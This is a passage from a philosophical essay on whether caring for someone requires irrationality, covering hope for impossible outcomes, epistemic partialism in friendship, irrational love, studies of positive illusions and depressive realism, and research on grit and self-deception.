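Suppose the treatment has failed and the child is certain to die. On the standard account, a parent who accepts this can no longer hope for a recovery. Bovens says she can only wish for one. Some philosophers are less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chignell allows hope for something physically impossible, such as the dead rising tomorrow.

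People seem to hope for what they know will not happen. Bovens describes lovers who know that a relationship is over and go on hoping. He thinks their minds are divided. One part still believes, against all the evidence, that things may improve, and the other part knows they won't. A parent at her child's deathbed might be divided in the same way. If so, she has the hope that step 2 describes, and she obviously cares. But a parent who has lost all hope of recovery still cares about her child. She can hope that the child will sleep tonight. After the child dies, she can hope that the child felt no pain, since people can hope about the past when they don't know what happened.

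Some hope may also have no definite object. The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel thought that an ill person has *absolute* hope if he realises that, even without a cure, not everything is necessarily lost. Someone with this hope doesn't predict any particular event, so poor odds can't show that he is mistaken. But Marcel connected absolute hope with faith in God, and someone who doubts that God exists could ask what supports it. Stonestreet discusses Martin's example of Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people. When European settlement made their traditional life of hunting and warfare impossible, he hoped for a new way of life that he couldn't yet imagine. Martin argues that no evidence could count decisively for or against such a hope. Unlike a parent who has seen the scans, Plenty Coups didn't know that what he hoped for was impossible.

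Even without hope, the parent will go on *wanting* her child to live. The philosopher Graham Oppy would say this is unreasonable. Teske (2023), in *"Nonsensical" Caring in Ali Smith's Fiction and Its Kierkegaardian Defence*, quotes Oppy's argument that desires aim to make the world fit them, and that a desire for the impossible cannot do this. Oppy concludes that nobody can reasonably want something while fully recognising that it is impossible. This would support the necessity claim even if the parent makes no mistake about the odds. Most people who care about others eventually lose some of them and want them back, and if that is irrational, it is hard to see how a fully rational agent could love someone who dies.

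But an unsatisfied desire is not a mistake in the way a false belief is. People should give up a belief when they learn that it is false, but an unsatisfied desire may still be a desire for something good. Martin holds that no rational norms apply to the desire in hope. It would be irrational for the parent to spend her savings on a cure she knew was useless, but the irrationality would lie in her choice of means. *Hoping and Intending* suggests marking the difference by tying hope to what people intend, which it uses to explain both the rational limits on hope and how hope differs from wishing. A parent who only wishes that her child could live need not intend to do anything about it.

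Oppy's principle also seems to count too many desires as irrational. Nobody can change the past, so under his principle it would be irrational to want a famine of the last century not to have happened. He could answer that this is a wish, and that his principle covers only desires that people are trying to satisfy. But the bereaved parent could then say that hers is a wish too, so the principle doesn't cover it.

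Some people go further and act for the sake of someone they know they can't help. Teske collects examples from Ali Smith's novels. Clare, whose sister Sara has died in a fall, eats toast slowly to remember for Sara what it tastes like, although she tells herself that Sara can't hear her. Teske looks for a defence of such caring in the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who thought the one real danger is that people fail to practise mercy, whether or not it relieves anyone's need. Kierkegaard's defence depends on religious assumptions, but some cases don't require it. Teske also mentions nonbelievers who light a candle on a loved one's grave, convinced that it won't comfort the dead. If they do it to express their love, they aren't attempting anything impossible.

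## Whether love requires a flattering view of the loved person

A parent can judge the odds of a treatment correctly and still think too well of her child, believing the child to be braver, cleverer or kinder than anything the child has done suggests. If love requires such beliefs, step 2 is true for a reason unrelated to medical odds, because her hopes for the child's future would rest on an inflated view of the child. A fully rational agent would not hold that view, and so could not love the child.

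Philosophers have discussed this question mainly in connection with friendship. *Epistemic partialism* is the view that good friends should be biased in each other's favour. Mason (2023) notes in *Epistemic Partialism* that the arguments about friends extend easily to partners and children.

### The poetry reading and the rumour

Simon Keller's example, from "Friendship and Belief" (2004), is Rebecca, who is about to read her poems at a café and hopes to impress a literary agent. Her friend Eric didn't know that she wrote poetry, but he is a regular at the café and knows that the poetry there is almost always poor. Keller thinks that Eric, as a good friend, should not expect Rebecca's poems to be bad, although he would expect it of a stranger's. During the reading he should look for strengths and play down weaknesses, and he may end up admiring poems that he would have dismissed if a stranger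 had read them. The argument is roughly this:

1. Good friends support each other and are open to seeing things as the other does.
2. This support includes what they think as well as what they say and do. People want a friend who is on their side, Keller writes, "not one who's good at faking it".
3. Eric's evidence suggests that the poems will be bad, and his friendship with Rebecca is not evidence that they will be good.

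Therefore Eric can sometimes be the best friend to Rebecca only by believing more than his evidence supports.

In Sarah Stroud's example, from "Epistemic Partiality in Friendship" (2006), someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person and then never returned that person's calls, knowingly breaking their heart. You have heard nothing about this before. Stroud argues as follows:

1. Friendship rests partly on esteem for a friend's character, and friends commit themselves to keeping that good opinion.
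2. A good friend defends Sam to other people, and does not privately believe the worst while doing so.
3. To keep her good opinion, she questions damaging evidence about Sam more severely than she would for a stranger, and looks harder for innocent explanations.
4. Ordinary standards of rational belief do not allow this, because it goes further than her evidence about Sam justifies.

Therefore good friends must be somewhat irrational.

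Neither philosopher expects friends to be blind to each other's flaws. Keller allows that Eric may listen as sympathetically as he can and still conclude that the poems are no good. Many people seem to share the partialists' view. Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, cites studies in which participants said that a wrongdoer's close friend should hold more optimistic beliefs than the participants themselves thought the evidence allowed.

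Keller's conclusion is too weak to establish the necessity claim. In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, Kawall (2013) points out that almost any commitment can sometimes require bad reasoning. An evil genius might threaten to hurt your family unless you take a pill that makes you hallucinate, but this would not show that caring about a family is irrational. In the later *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, Keller (2018) says only that in some perfectly good friendships people are willing to adjust their beliefs for each other's benefit. He adds that friendship serves needs people have because they are not fully virtuous. If Rebecca needs Eric's inflated opinion because she lacks confidence, a more confident friend might not need it.

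Stroud goes further and calls biased ways of forming beliefs constitutive of friendship. But even her argument is about being a *good* friend. Someone who believes the rumour about Sam may be disloyal and still worry about what will happen to him.

### Explaining the cases without bias

Eric may come to different beliefs about Rebecca's poems because he listens more carefully. Kawall gives the example of two people walking into a pub, where the whisky drinker notices the whiskies, the beer drinker notices the beers, and both form true beliefs. Similarly, Eric may notice a clever running metaphor that he would have missed in a stranger's poem. But attention can also distort his judgment. If he would hear five strengths and five weaknesses in a stranger's poem, but hears ten strengths and no weaknesses in Rebecca's, he will probably think too highly of hers, even if each strength is real.

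Friends also know more about each other than strangers do. Suppose that three in ten strangers would treat a lover as Sam supposedly did, but after years of seeing how Sam treats people, you think there is only a one in twenty chance that he would. Suppose also that you are four times as likely to hear this report if it is true as if it is false. For a stranger, the report raises the odds of guilt from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, a probability of about 0.63. For Sam, it raises them from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17. The same report therefore justifies thinking that the stranger probably did it and that Sam probably didn't.

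Stroud accepts that friends have extra evidence, but she thinks their loyalty goes beyond it. A friend who talked herself into lowering her estimate from 0.17 to 0.02 would be loyal in this way. It is hard to see what Sam could complain about if a friend stopped at 0.17.

Other philosophers have tried to show that friends can be somewhat more generous to each other without being irrational. Kawall suggests that people need stronger evidence before thinking badly of a friend, because doing so wrongly can cause serious harm. Hawley (2014), in *Partiality and prejudice in trusting*, asks whether friendship gives people reasons for trust that go beyond their evidence. She points out that the supposed conflict between friendship and rationality assumes that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude. If the evidence about Sam permits either believing the story or suspending judgement, his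 friend can rationally suspend judgement. Sanford Goldberg adds that a friend's own word is evidence. Sam would risk the friendship by lying to you, so if he denies the story, you have more reason to believe him than a stranger would.

Croce and Jope, in *Understanding Friendship*, reply that such generosity is a form of motivated reasoning. Their example is Nina, a football fan who accepts good news about her team when its probability reaches 0.9, but bad news only at 0.95. Each of her beliefs has good evidence, yet she will collect more favourable beliefs than unfavourable ones, and more of the favourable ones will probably be false. She can work this out herself. Croce and Jope contrast her with a quiz contestant who triple-checks every fact about horses. He also has a motive for his high standards, but he applies them to all the facts alike, so they don't favour one side.

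This is a good objection to a friend who believes good things about Sam more readily than bad ones. It doesn't apply to a friend who keeps her credence in the rumour at 0.17, the level the evidence supports, but wants more evidence before she confronts him or repeats the story. Her higher standard affects only what she does about the rumour.

### Hope, worry and holding back

Eric can also be partial to Rebecca in what he feels. Kawall imagines him sadly expecting the poems to be poor, worrying about her decision to read, and hoping to find that he is wrong. A bad friend would not mind if she failed, or would enjoy it. According to Mason, Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff also explain partiality by attitudes other than belief. Mason adds that hoping for a friend's success may express at least as much care as believing in it. If these philosophers are right, hope and fear are a large part of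 how friends care about each other, which gives step 1 some support. But this does not support step 2, because Eric's hope and worry both depend on his thinking that the reading may go badly.

Trying to hold the flattering belief also raises practical difficulties. People usually can't believe something just because it would be kind. Eric might instead train himself to think well of Rebecca in general, but then he would do so even when she needed honest advice rather than encouragement. Kawall gives the example of someone who says that a friend "enjoys a drink or two" and has things under control, when a more critical friend might have noticed the drinking problem.

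Soter offers a compromise for people who still think that friends owe each other something in how they think about each other. Suppose Mateo has good evidence that his best friend Shelby cheated in a statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her arm, which now has a smudge of ink on it, and she has cheated and lied about it before. Soter proposes that Mateo should go on believing what the evidence supports but *accept* that Shelby has not been shown to be guilty. Mateo would then stop his belief from having its usual effects. He wouldn't brood over why she would cheat, plan around her failing the class, or keep recalling the last time she cheated, and he might still give her an important part in their next project.

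Soter compares acceptance to suppressing anger. A person can be justly angry and still keep the anger out of her voice and her decisions, but this takes effort for as long as the anger lasts. Acceptance also takes continued effort, since Mateo has to keep correcting his habits of thought. It resembles Pettit's hope, in which people act as if the outcome they want will happen, and has the same limits. If Shelby asked Mateo whether to confess, he would advise her badly unless he used his actual estimate.

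Shelby may wish that Mateo simply believed her. But by holding back in this way, he would be doing a great deal for her because he cares about her, and his credence would still match his evidence.

### Whether a good friend would want the bias

Croce and Jope object that the poetry case leaves out whether Rebecca's poems are any good. Eric's faith in her seems generous if she is about to win over the agent. But if she is about to embarrass herself, a caring friend would try to lower her expectations, and sharing her illusion would only leave her to be disappointed. Keller could answer that Eric should be biased only when the flattering belief is true, but then Eric would have to know whether the poems are good before deciding what to believe about them.

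Kawall argues that if a flattering belief plays no part in keeping a friendship going, friendship doesn't require it, and if it does play a part, then to that extent the friend loves an improved picture of the person. Stroud replies that the friendship may have begun with an accurate view of the person's merits. This helps explain how the friendship started, but bias may now maintain it. Kawall also asks us to imagine three friends, A, B and C, whom we overrate so much that C seems as good as B really is. If we can love C when we wrongly think he has those merits, we can love B, who does have them, without bias. It is then unclear why we would need to think B better than he is.

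These arguments are strongest for friendships based on esteem. A parent does not usually choose her child for the child's merits, and she may love a cowardly or unkind child as much as a brave one. She therefore has less to lose by admitting the child's faults, which makes it easier to love the child without a flattering view. In the earlier case of Allison, who misread the signs of her daughter's learning difficulties, her flattering belief could also have kept her from getting her daughter help.

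People may overrate their friends simply because they like them. The bias would then be an effect of friendship rather than a part of it, just as taking too many photographs of one's children is an effect of loving them.

### Irrational love

McKeever and Saunders (2022) are more favourable to irrationality. In *Irrational Love*, they argue that romantic love is often irrational and that some of this irrationality makes it more valuable. Love can be irrational because it does not fit the loved person or the relationship, or because it harms the lover's own interests. They find irrationality in whom people love, how much they love them, and how large a part love plays in their lives. Romeo and Juliet are irrational in all three ways. They barely know each other, love each other far more than their short acquaintance warrants, and die for it. Yet audiences are moved by their tragedy and rarely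 think them merely stupid.

McKeever and Saunders give two reasons for valuing irrational love. People find it easier to stay with a partner if they convince themselves that this partner is the best one for them, even when that isn't quite true. And loving someone too much can be exciting and make a person feel especially alive. McKeever and Saunders imagine a potion that removes everything irrational from love, so that people love the right person, at the right time, exactly the right amount. They think something important would be missing.

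This is a claim about what makes love *better*. The necessity claim is that love is *impossible* without irrationality, and the potion suggests otherwise, since the people who drink it still love each other. McKeever and Saunders come close to the stronger claim when they write that love seems "to almost require at least some over-valuing" of the loved person, and that someone who constantly calculated whether a partner deserved a gift might not be in love. But in the same passage they say that proportionate love is imaginable, though rare. A rational person also has no reason to keep recalculating what her partner deserves, since she would learn little from it and it would spoil their time together.

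Commitment doesn't seem to require overrating a partner either. If a woman loves Adam only because he is kind and funny, she appears to have a reason to leave him when she meets James, who is kinder and funnier. She could avoid this by persuading herself that nobody is kinder or funnier than Adam. But if she values her relationship with Adam, as Kolodny thinks lovers do, she has a reason to stay even while admitting that James is kinder and funnier. McKeever and Saunders object that people can value a relationship without love, and love someone without valuing the relationship. Their objection counts against defining love as valuing a relationship, but she would still have a good reason to stay with Adam.

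Some of their best examples involve no mistake about the loved person. They quote a woman who knew that the man she loved gambled, sometimes drank too much and hardly read a book, but who dwelt on his wavy hair, his laugh and the way he mixed a martini. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Joel and Clementine learn that they have been in love before and that it ended badly, and they decide to try again. Their choice may be unwise, but they make it without denying the evidence.

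Frankfurt would deny that the woman's love is irrational, since he thinks love needs no reasons. McKeever and Saunders reply that a lover can still give someone an unreasonable amount of importance. They also consider the objection that if irrational love is valuable, it must be appropriate and therefore rational. They answer that love can add value to a life without fitting its object, which parallels D'Arms and Jacobson's distinction between whether an emotion is fitting and whether it is good to have. This distinction is sensible, but it implies only that a fully rational lover might miss out on some of love's value, not that she would fail to love.

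### Love as accurate attention

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch held almost the opposite of step 2. She thought people usually see others through their own fears, vanity and wishes, and that loving someone involves the difficult work of seeing them as they are. Her best-known example, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She always behaves perfectly towards her daughter-in-law but privately finds her common, noisy and childish. She then reflects that she may be snobbish and jealous, decides to look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and delightfully youthful.

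In Murdoch's example, a mother-in-law comes to think better of her daughter-in-law, as a partialist would recommend. A sceptic might suspect that she has talked herself into it for the sake of family peace. Murdoch accepts that this could happen but asks us to imagine a case in which it doesn't. The new opinion can be more accurate because snobbery and jealousy had distorted the old one, so a generous view of someone is not always biased.

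David Velleman also treats love as a response to something real. As McKeever and Saunders summarise his account, love is a fitting response to other people as rational beings, and especially to their capacity for love. Almost any child has or will develop this capacity, so a parent would not need to exaggerate her child's talents to have something to love. Velleman's view is less helpful in explaining why she loves her own child more than the one next door.

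Troy Jollimore takes a middle position, holding that only loving attention lets us fully appreciate what is valuable in another person, but that it risks error. Martha Nussbaum, writing about one of Murdoch's novels, goes further and suggests that love includes a willingness to close one's eyes to the loved person's imperfections. This need not involve a false belief. A husband who has known for thirty years that his wife is untidy may stop looking at the mess without forgetting that it is there.

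Croce and Jope argue that friends must understand who the other person really is. They discuss Donna McLean, who was engaged to a man and later discovered that he was an undercover police officer, already married, with an invented past. On their view, the two were never genuine friends. This seems right about the relationship, but accuracy seems too strict a requirement for caring, because she could sincerely have been concerned for the man she thought she knew. She was not irrational either, since he had deliberately misled her. Katherine Dormandy's view that accurate beliefs make love *excellent* is easier to accept. It implies that a parent who overrates her child still loves the child, though less well than she might.

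### Studies of idealised partners

Psychologists have tested whether people in happy relationships see their partners too favourably, and Stroud cites this research in support of partialism. The study philosophers discuss most is "The Benefits of Positive Illusions" (1996), in which Sandra Murray, John Holmes and Dale Griffin asked dating and married couples to rate themselves, their partners and their ideal partners on a list of personal qualities. On average, people rated their partners more highly than the partners rated themselves, and people with a larger gap between the two ratings were happier with the relationship.

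Murray, Holmes and Griffin had no independent measure of what people were like, so they compared each person's rating of their partner with the partner's self-rating. If a man rates his honesty at 6 on a nine-point scale and his wife rates it at 8, the difference of 2 counts as her illusion. Kawall objects that the wife may be right. If an abusive husband has destroyed a talented woman's confidence, friends who rate her abilities highly would count as having illusions about her, although they see her more accurately than she sees herself. The method can also miss real illusions. Many people overrate themselves, and if a wife shares her vain husband's opinion of himself, their ratings match and she counts as having no illusion.

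In a later study, Murray and colleagues (2011) followed newlyweds through their first three years of marriage. Satisfaction fell markedly on average, but people who at the start saw an imperfect spouse as close to their ideal showed no decline. This is better evidence than a single survey because the favourable view preceded the outcome. Still, the researchers could not randomly assign people to idealise their spouses, and people may do so partly because they already see signs that the marriage will go well.

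Garth Fletcher and Patrick Kerr (2010) combined studies of romantic relationships and separated two meanings of "accuracy". Suppose a husband deserves 8 for honesty, 6 for humour and 3 for patience, and his wife gives him 9, 7 and 4. She is biased, since each rating is a point too high. But she *tracks* his qualities perfectly, because her ratings rise and fall with them, and she knows not to rely on his patience. Fletcher and Kerr found a substantial correlation of 0.47 for tracking across 98 studies, and a much smaller effect of 0.09 for favourable bias across 48 studies. The two were unrelated, so people who flattered their partners more did not track them any worse.

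Lovers therefore seem to know their partners fairly well and to see them slightly too favorably. McKeever and Saunders cite the 1996 study to suggest that some illusion may be critical for love to be fully *satisfying*, but people can love in relationships that don't fully satisfy them. Kawall also doubts that satisfaction shows what friendship requires, since friends who flatter each other may lose the chance to learn about themselves and improve. All these results are also averages, so even with a small overall bias, many people could rate their partners accurately or too harshly. Step 2 would be true only if none of those people loved their partners.

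## Whether self-deception keeps people committed

Caring often has to last for years, despite much that is discouraging. According to step 2, self-deception sustains the hopes and fears that make up caring. Even if a parent first loved her child with a clear view of the child and the odds, her love might fade unless she told herself that looking after the child was easier, or more likely to succeed, than it is. This is partly a psychological claim, and psychologists have tested some of its predictions.

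### Rorty and Ibsen on necessary illusions

The philosopher Amélie Rorty defended something close to this claim in a 1994 paper. The Marginalian's *User-Friendly Self-Deception* quotes her as writing that without some kind of self-deception, "our dedications, our friendships, our work, our causes would collapse". She argues that most worthwhile things require sacrifices and that people have mixed feelings about them. Couples who decide to have children ignore what they know about how parents and children usually get on. Philosophers who devote themselves to writing philosophy forget how little of it they are willing to read. Rorty thinks that people who kept such facts in mind would lose the energy and ease they need to succeed. Their friends help them ignore these facts, often by tactfully saying nothing.

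Much of what Rorty describes is not the kind of self-deception that step 2 requires. She says that self-deceivers need not believe anything false, because they can attend to something true but irrelevant. A mother changing sheets at four in the morning may think about her daughter's first words instead of the broken nights still to come. If she would answer honestly when asked about those nights, she has no belief that goes against the evidence. Rorty's example also concerns the *decision* to have children. Perhaps some people need to forget the hardships to make that decision, but people who have a second child usually remember what the first was like, and they go on caring about both.

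Henrik Ibsen's play *The Wild Duck* (1884) contains a famous defence of living by an illusion. Hjalmar Ekdal, a photographer, believes he is working on a great invention that will restore his family's name. His neighbour Dr Relling encourages him, because he thinks that taking away an average person's "life-lie" also takes away his happiness. But Gregers Werle, a friend who wants the truth told whatever the consequences, reveals that Hjalmar's wife Gina was once involved with Gregers's father. Hjalmar begins to doubt that he is the father of their daughter, Hedvig. He pushes her away, and she shoots herself.

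Other people had kept the facts about Hedvig from Hjalmar, so his illusion about her was not self-deception. In the play, his love as a father seems to die along with that illusion, but Gina knew the facts all along and looked after Hedvig steadily. Hjalmar does work to maintain an illusion about his invention, but it makes him no better as a father. He lies on the sofa thinking about it while Gina runs the business, and he lets Hedvig, who is losing her sight, strain her eyes retouching photographs for him.

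### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave a better defence of believing ahead of the evidence. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he writes that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". For example, you are more likely to come to like me if I am willing to assume that you will. If I stay aloof until I have proof, you probably never will. James also describes a mountain climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap and is more likely to make it if he trusts himself.

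Beliefs of this kind need not exceed the evidence. Suppose a climber makes the leap 5 times in 10 when she doubts herself and 9 times in 10 when she is confident. If she jumps with a credence of 0.9, her credence is right. A credence of 0.5 would also be right, because her doubt would lower her chance to 0.5. She would be overconfident only if her credence were higher than the chance it gave her, for instance if a credence of 0.9 raised her chance only to 0.7.

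Van Leeuwen (2009), in *Self-Deception Won't Make You Happy*, makes a similar point against the psychologist Shelley Taylor, who argues that illusions about ourselves help us succeed. He replies that if believing I can succeed leads me to succeed, the belief was not an illusion. He allows that an exaggerated estimate might raise someone's chances, though not to the level estimated, as in the overconfident climber's case. But he sees no evidence that this happens in the situations Taylor discusses, or that people in them estimate probabilities at all.

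The parent of the sick child has less to gain. Her confidence may comfort the child, which may make the treatment easier to tolerate. But the 5 in 100 figure comes from children whose parents were presumably hopeful too, and nothing suggests that greater confidence would make the drug work.

Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett asked in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) whether natural selection has ever favoured false beliefs because they are useful. They doubted most candidates. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass, for example, may be following a cautious rule without believing each time that a predator is there. They took positive illusions most seriously, meaning slightly too favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or someone close. If they are right, people who overrated themselves and their families a little had more descendants. This would help explain why such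 illusions are common, but it wouldn't make them necessary for caring, just as a taste for sugar probably helped our ancestors get enough food but isn't necessary for eating.

### Positive illusions about oneself

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Taylor and Jonathon Brown reviewed the psychological evidence and argued that mentally healthy people typically overrate their own qualities, their control over events and their future. Van Leeuwen quotes an example from a later book by Taylor, about interviews with drivers whose accidents had put them in hospital. These drivers described their skills in almost the same terms as drivers with no accidents did, and judged themselves better than average even when they had caused the crash.

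Taylor and Brown claimed that such illusions help people be happy, work productively and care about others. The claim about caring would support step 2, but the evidence for it was indirect. Illusions tend to go with good moods, and people in good moods are more willing to help. Yet an experimenter can put someone in a good mood with a small present, which involves no false belief. Helping a stranger for a minute is also very different from looking after a child for years.

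Randall Colvin and Jack Block (1994) reviewed the evidence for all three illusions and concluded that nobody had shown them to be part of mental health. Many of the studies they reviewed had no independent measure of the truth, and neither did the 1996 study of couples. In 1995 Colvin, Block and David Funder published research that included long-term studies and laboratory observation. Van Leeuwen reports that, in this research, people who tended to overrate themselves behaved in ways that observers judged bad for their relations with others. On this evidence, overrating oneself may make it harder to get along with the people one cares about.

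When illusions and happiness go together, the happiness may cause the illusions. Van Leeuwen argues that if flattering beliefs made people happy, there would be fewer miserable people who know they are intelligent and successful. These cases are easy to explain if cheerful people overrate themselves *because* they are cheerful. He also asks readers to estimate their driving ability relative to other people's, then subtract 15 percentile points for the usual bias. His own estimate drops from the 65th percentile to the 50th, and he feels no worse. This is a weak test, because driving well is not central to most people's lives. A mother who had to lower her opinion of herself *as a mother* might be badly shaken. Van Leeuwen could answer that what she needs is a sense of her own worth, which he thinks every human being is entitled to, however average.

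He also doubts that most positive illusions are cases of self-deception. A man who assumes without much evidence that he cooks better than average has no contrary evidence to resist. Most of Taylor's healthy subjects seem to be like him. The parent who has heard the doctors' figures, however, has to keep ignoring what she knows if she believes that her child will recover. Van Leeuwen thinks that evidence we refuse to consider continues to trouble us, so self-deceivers are more likely to feel a constant low-grade anxiety than bliss. He admits that he knows of no study comparing this anxiety with the pain of facing the truth.

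In 1994 Taylor and Brown added a qualification that weakens the support for step 2. They wrote that people's illusions are quite modest while they are deciding what to do and much stronger once they are acting on the decision. These "windows of realism", as they called the periods of deciding, would let a parent weigh a treatment soberly and then be cheerful at the bedside. Van Leeuwen thinks people who can do this still have a grip on reality and may only be imagining a good outcome. At the least, they stay committed even when they look at the facts.

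### Depressed people and the light

If illusions keep people engaged with life, we might expect people who see things accurately to be less engaged. For decades, research on depression seemed to confirm this. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) asked students to estimate how much control they had over a light. On each trial, a student either pressed a button or did not, and then saw whether the light came on. The student's real control was the difference between how often the light came on after pressing and after not pressing. If it came on 75 per cent of the time in both cases, the button did nothing. Students who were not depressed tended to think they had some control even when they had none, if the light came on often or won them money. Depressed students were more accurate, a pattern psychologists called *depressive realism*.

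Later researchers found a much smaller effect, or none. Michael Moore and David Fresco (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found that depressed people were more realistic by only 0.07 standard deviations. Depressed people were also biased in a favourable direction, by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for everyone else. The difference between the groups was only 0.03 in studies that had an objective standard of accuracy.

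Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. HealthDay (2022) reports that among the students, depression made little difference to how much control people thought they had and had no effect on overconfidence. The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the idea appeals to many people but that "the evidence just isn't there to sustain it".

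But the largest recent review, Yeung, Lam and Chan's *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (2026), combined results from 130 articles and 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. Severely depressed patients were especially likely to misjudge. Depressed people were more likely to do better on complex tasks, on tasks about themselves, and on tasks about control like the one with the light. Alloy and Abramson may therefore have found a real effect in one kind of judgement, but it does not extend to judgement in general. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a LessWrong forum post reviewing the early replications, also mentions a study in which the effect weakened as the settings became more natural.

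Healthy people may also be less prone to illusions of control than Taylor and Brown believed. Psychologists have long thought that people feel more likely to win if they can choose, say, their own lottery ticket, even though every ticket has the same chance. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choice rarely had this effect. When people who had a choice did feel more likely to win, it was because some of them already believed the options differed.

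Bortolotti and Antrobus review research of this kind in *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* and recommend caution about linking accurate beliefs to poor mental health. Even a strong link would be far from enough to support step 2. Depression can take away a mother's interest in her family, and it might separately make her better at judging whether a button works. Researchers would have to show that she lost interest *because* her judgement had improved. None of these experiments tested that or measured how much anyone cared about another person.

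### Fantasies and obstacles

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied more directly what keeps people working towards their goals. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden published a study of 25 obese women who had joined a weight-loss programme. At the start, the women said how likely they thought they were to succeed and imagined scenes such as meeting a friend after the programme ended. A year later, those who had expected to succeed had lost more weight. But those with the most pleasant daydreams had lost about 11 kilograms less than those with less pleasant ones. Oettingen argues that people who enjoy success in their imagination feel less need to work for it. The study was small, and the women were not randomly assigned to daydream, but she later found similar patterns in other groups, including graduates looking for jobs.

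Oettingen recommends *mental contrasting*, in which people imagine getting what they want and then imagine the main obstacle in their way. In her experiments, this made people try harder when they had good reason to expect success, and they tended to let the goal go when they didn't. Those who only fantasised put in much the same effort whatever their chances.

A father whose daughter is learning to walk again after an accident could use this method. He would picture her walking to school, then think about how much she dreads the exercises. He could then plan for the dread, perhaps by doing the exercises with her. If he had convinced himself that she would recover anyway, he would have less reason to plan.

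Van Leeuwen recommends something similar, which he calls *honest imagining*. People who practise it take in their whole situation, form beliefs about it by their usual standards, and then imagine a way of being happy in it and how to get there. His example is Duke Senior in Shakespeare's *As You Like It*, whose brother has driven him from court into a forest. The Duke feels the cold, doesn't pretend it is mild, and says it teaches him what he is. Van Leeuwen thinks the benefits people credit to positive illusions mostly come from imagining a good outcome, which they can do without believing it will happen. Oettingen's results support him only if people imagine the obstacles as well.

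A parent who honestly contrasts the recovery she wants for her child with odds of one in twenty may stop trying for it. A defender of step 2 might point to such cases, but a parent who has given up on a cure still cares about her child, and may turn to easing the child's pain for that reason.

### Grit

Some goals take years, and people who drop them whenever the odds look poor will never reach them. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) discuss the ability to persevere with such goals, and point out that people often quit without any failure of willpower, because setbacks convince them that they won't succeed. Suppose a student values a doctorate at 100 units and a law degree at 60, and is certain she could get the law degree. If she goes by expected value alone, she should switch to law as soon as her chance of finishing the doctorate drops below 0.6. One bad term might take it from 0.65 to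 0.55, even though a good term next would have brought it back.

The student could protect her commitment by deceiving herself, but Morton and Paul think that illusions tend to defeat their own purpose, because people who have them overlook what they need to improve. They propose that she can rationally raise her *evidential threshold*, the amount of evidence she requires before she changes her mind. Evidence about a distant goal is usually inconclusive, and they hold that equally rational people can differ in how much of it they require. Once the student commits to her goal, she has a good practical reason to require more than an outsider would. When she gets a bad grade, she acknowledges it, works on her writing and tracks her progress, but she doesn't yet conclude that she will fail. If bad news keeps coming, she eventually lowers her estimate of her chances sharply.

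The student's threshold makes her slower to believe good news as well as bad, unlike the double standard of Nina, the football fan, who requires better evidence for bad news about her team than for good news. Morton and Paul think the student loses little by being slow to believe good news, since she doesn't need extra optimism once she is confident enough to continue, and too much of it might stop her from working.

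Commitment can't make every goal reasonable. In one of Morton and Paul's examples, an adult who has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes, and has always failed, decides to become a world-class runner. Her new threshold does not apply to the evidence she already has, which shows that she will fail. Morton and Paul also think that a high threshold is too risky for some people. A student from a poor family who perseveres with a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to stay alert to early signs of failure.

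In *No Grit Without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) objects that Morton and Paul neglect the role of freedom in perseverance and can't explain how deliberation before a commitment fits with deliberation after it. The student can foresee that she will be harder to discourage once she commits herself, but it is not obvious why she should trust her later, more stubborn judgement over her present one. In earlier work, Marušić held that people who sincerely resolve to do something that is up to them should believe that they will do it. They may treat the difficulties as reasons to prepare, but not as grounds for predicting failure. Morton and Paul reply that people with hard goals usually don't know whether success *is* up to them.

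Rioux treats hope as a source of grit. According to PhilArchive's summary of her *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022), people who hope to achieve something through their own efforts attend to the good outcome and become readier to take risks for it. Morton and Paul are wary of separating hope from belief in this way. They compare a person who pursues a career while thinking she has hardly any chance of success to someone who climbs a ladder as if it were sound while believing it isn't. But they accept that hope makes more sense in serious illness, where people have no good alternatives.

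The sick child's parent is in that position. Morton and Paul's threshold would not help her much, because the figure of 5 in 100 leaves little room for reasonable disagreement. She also doesn't need it the way the student does. The student might rationally exchange the doctorate for a law degree, but the parent accepts no substitute for her child, so bad news about the treatment doesn't give her a reason to care about someone else.

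### Why caring calls for accuracy

Suppose a boy has been drinking a lot of water, losing weight and falling asleep at school. His father dreads illness, so he puts the thirst down to warm weather and the tiredness to a growth spurt. The boy has diabetes, and every week without treatment puts him in more danger. The father's love helps explain why he deceives himself, since he would have little to dread if he were indifferent to his son, but he fails the boy by delaying his treatment.

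Less dramatic mistakes can also harm a child. Van Leeuwen imagines a father who deceives himself into thinking that his son, who has ordinary abilities, is a natural at mathematics. Like Allison, the father may fail to get his child help, and he may also push the boy into a class that is too hard for him. Any parent can misjudge a child, but a self-deceived parent has to explain away the school report that would lead an honest one to correct the mistake.

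Mele's account of self-deception helps show why caring gives people a reason to resist it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes his idea that people require more evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would do them more harm. His example is a man accused of treason. The man's parents would suffer terribly if they wrongly believed him guilty, so they are easily persuaded that he is innocent. His fellow intelligence agents would be in danger if they wrongly believed him innocent, so they are harder to persuade.

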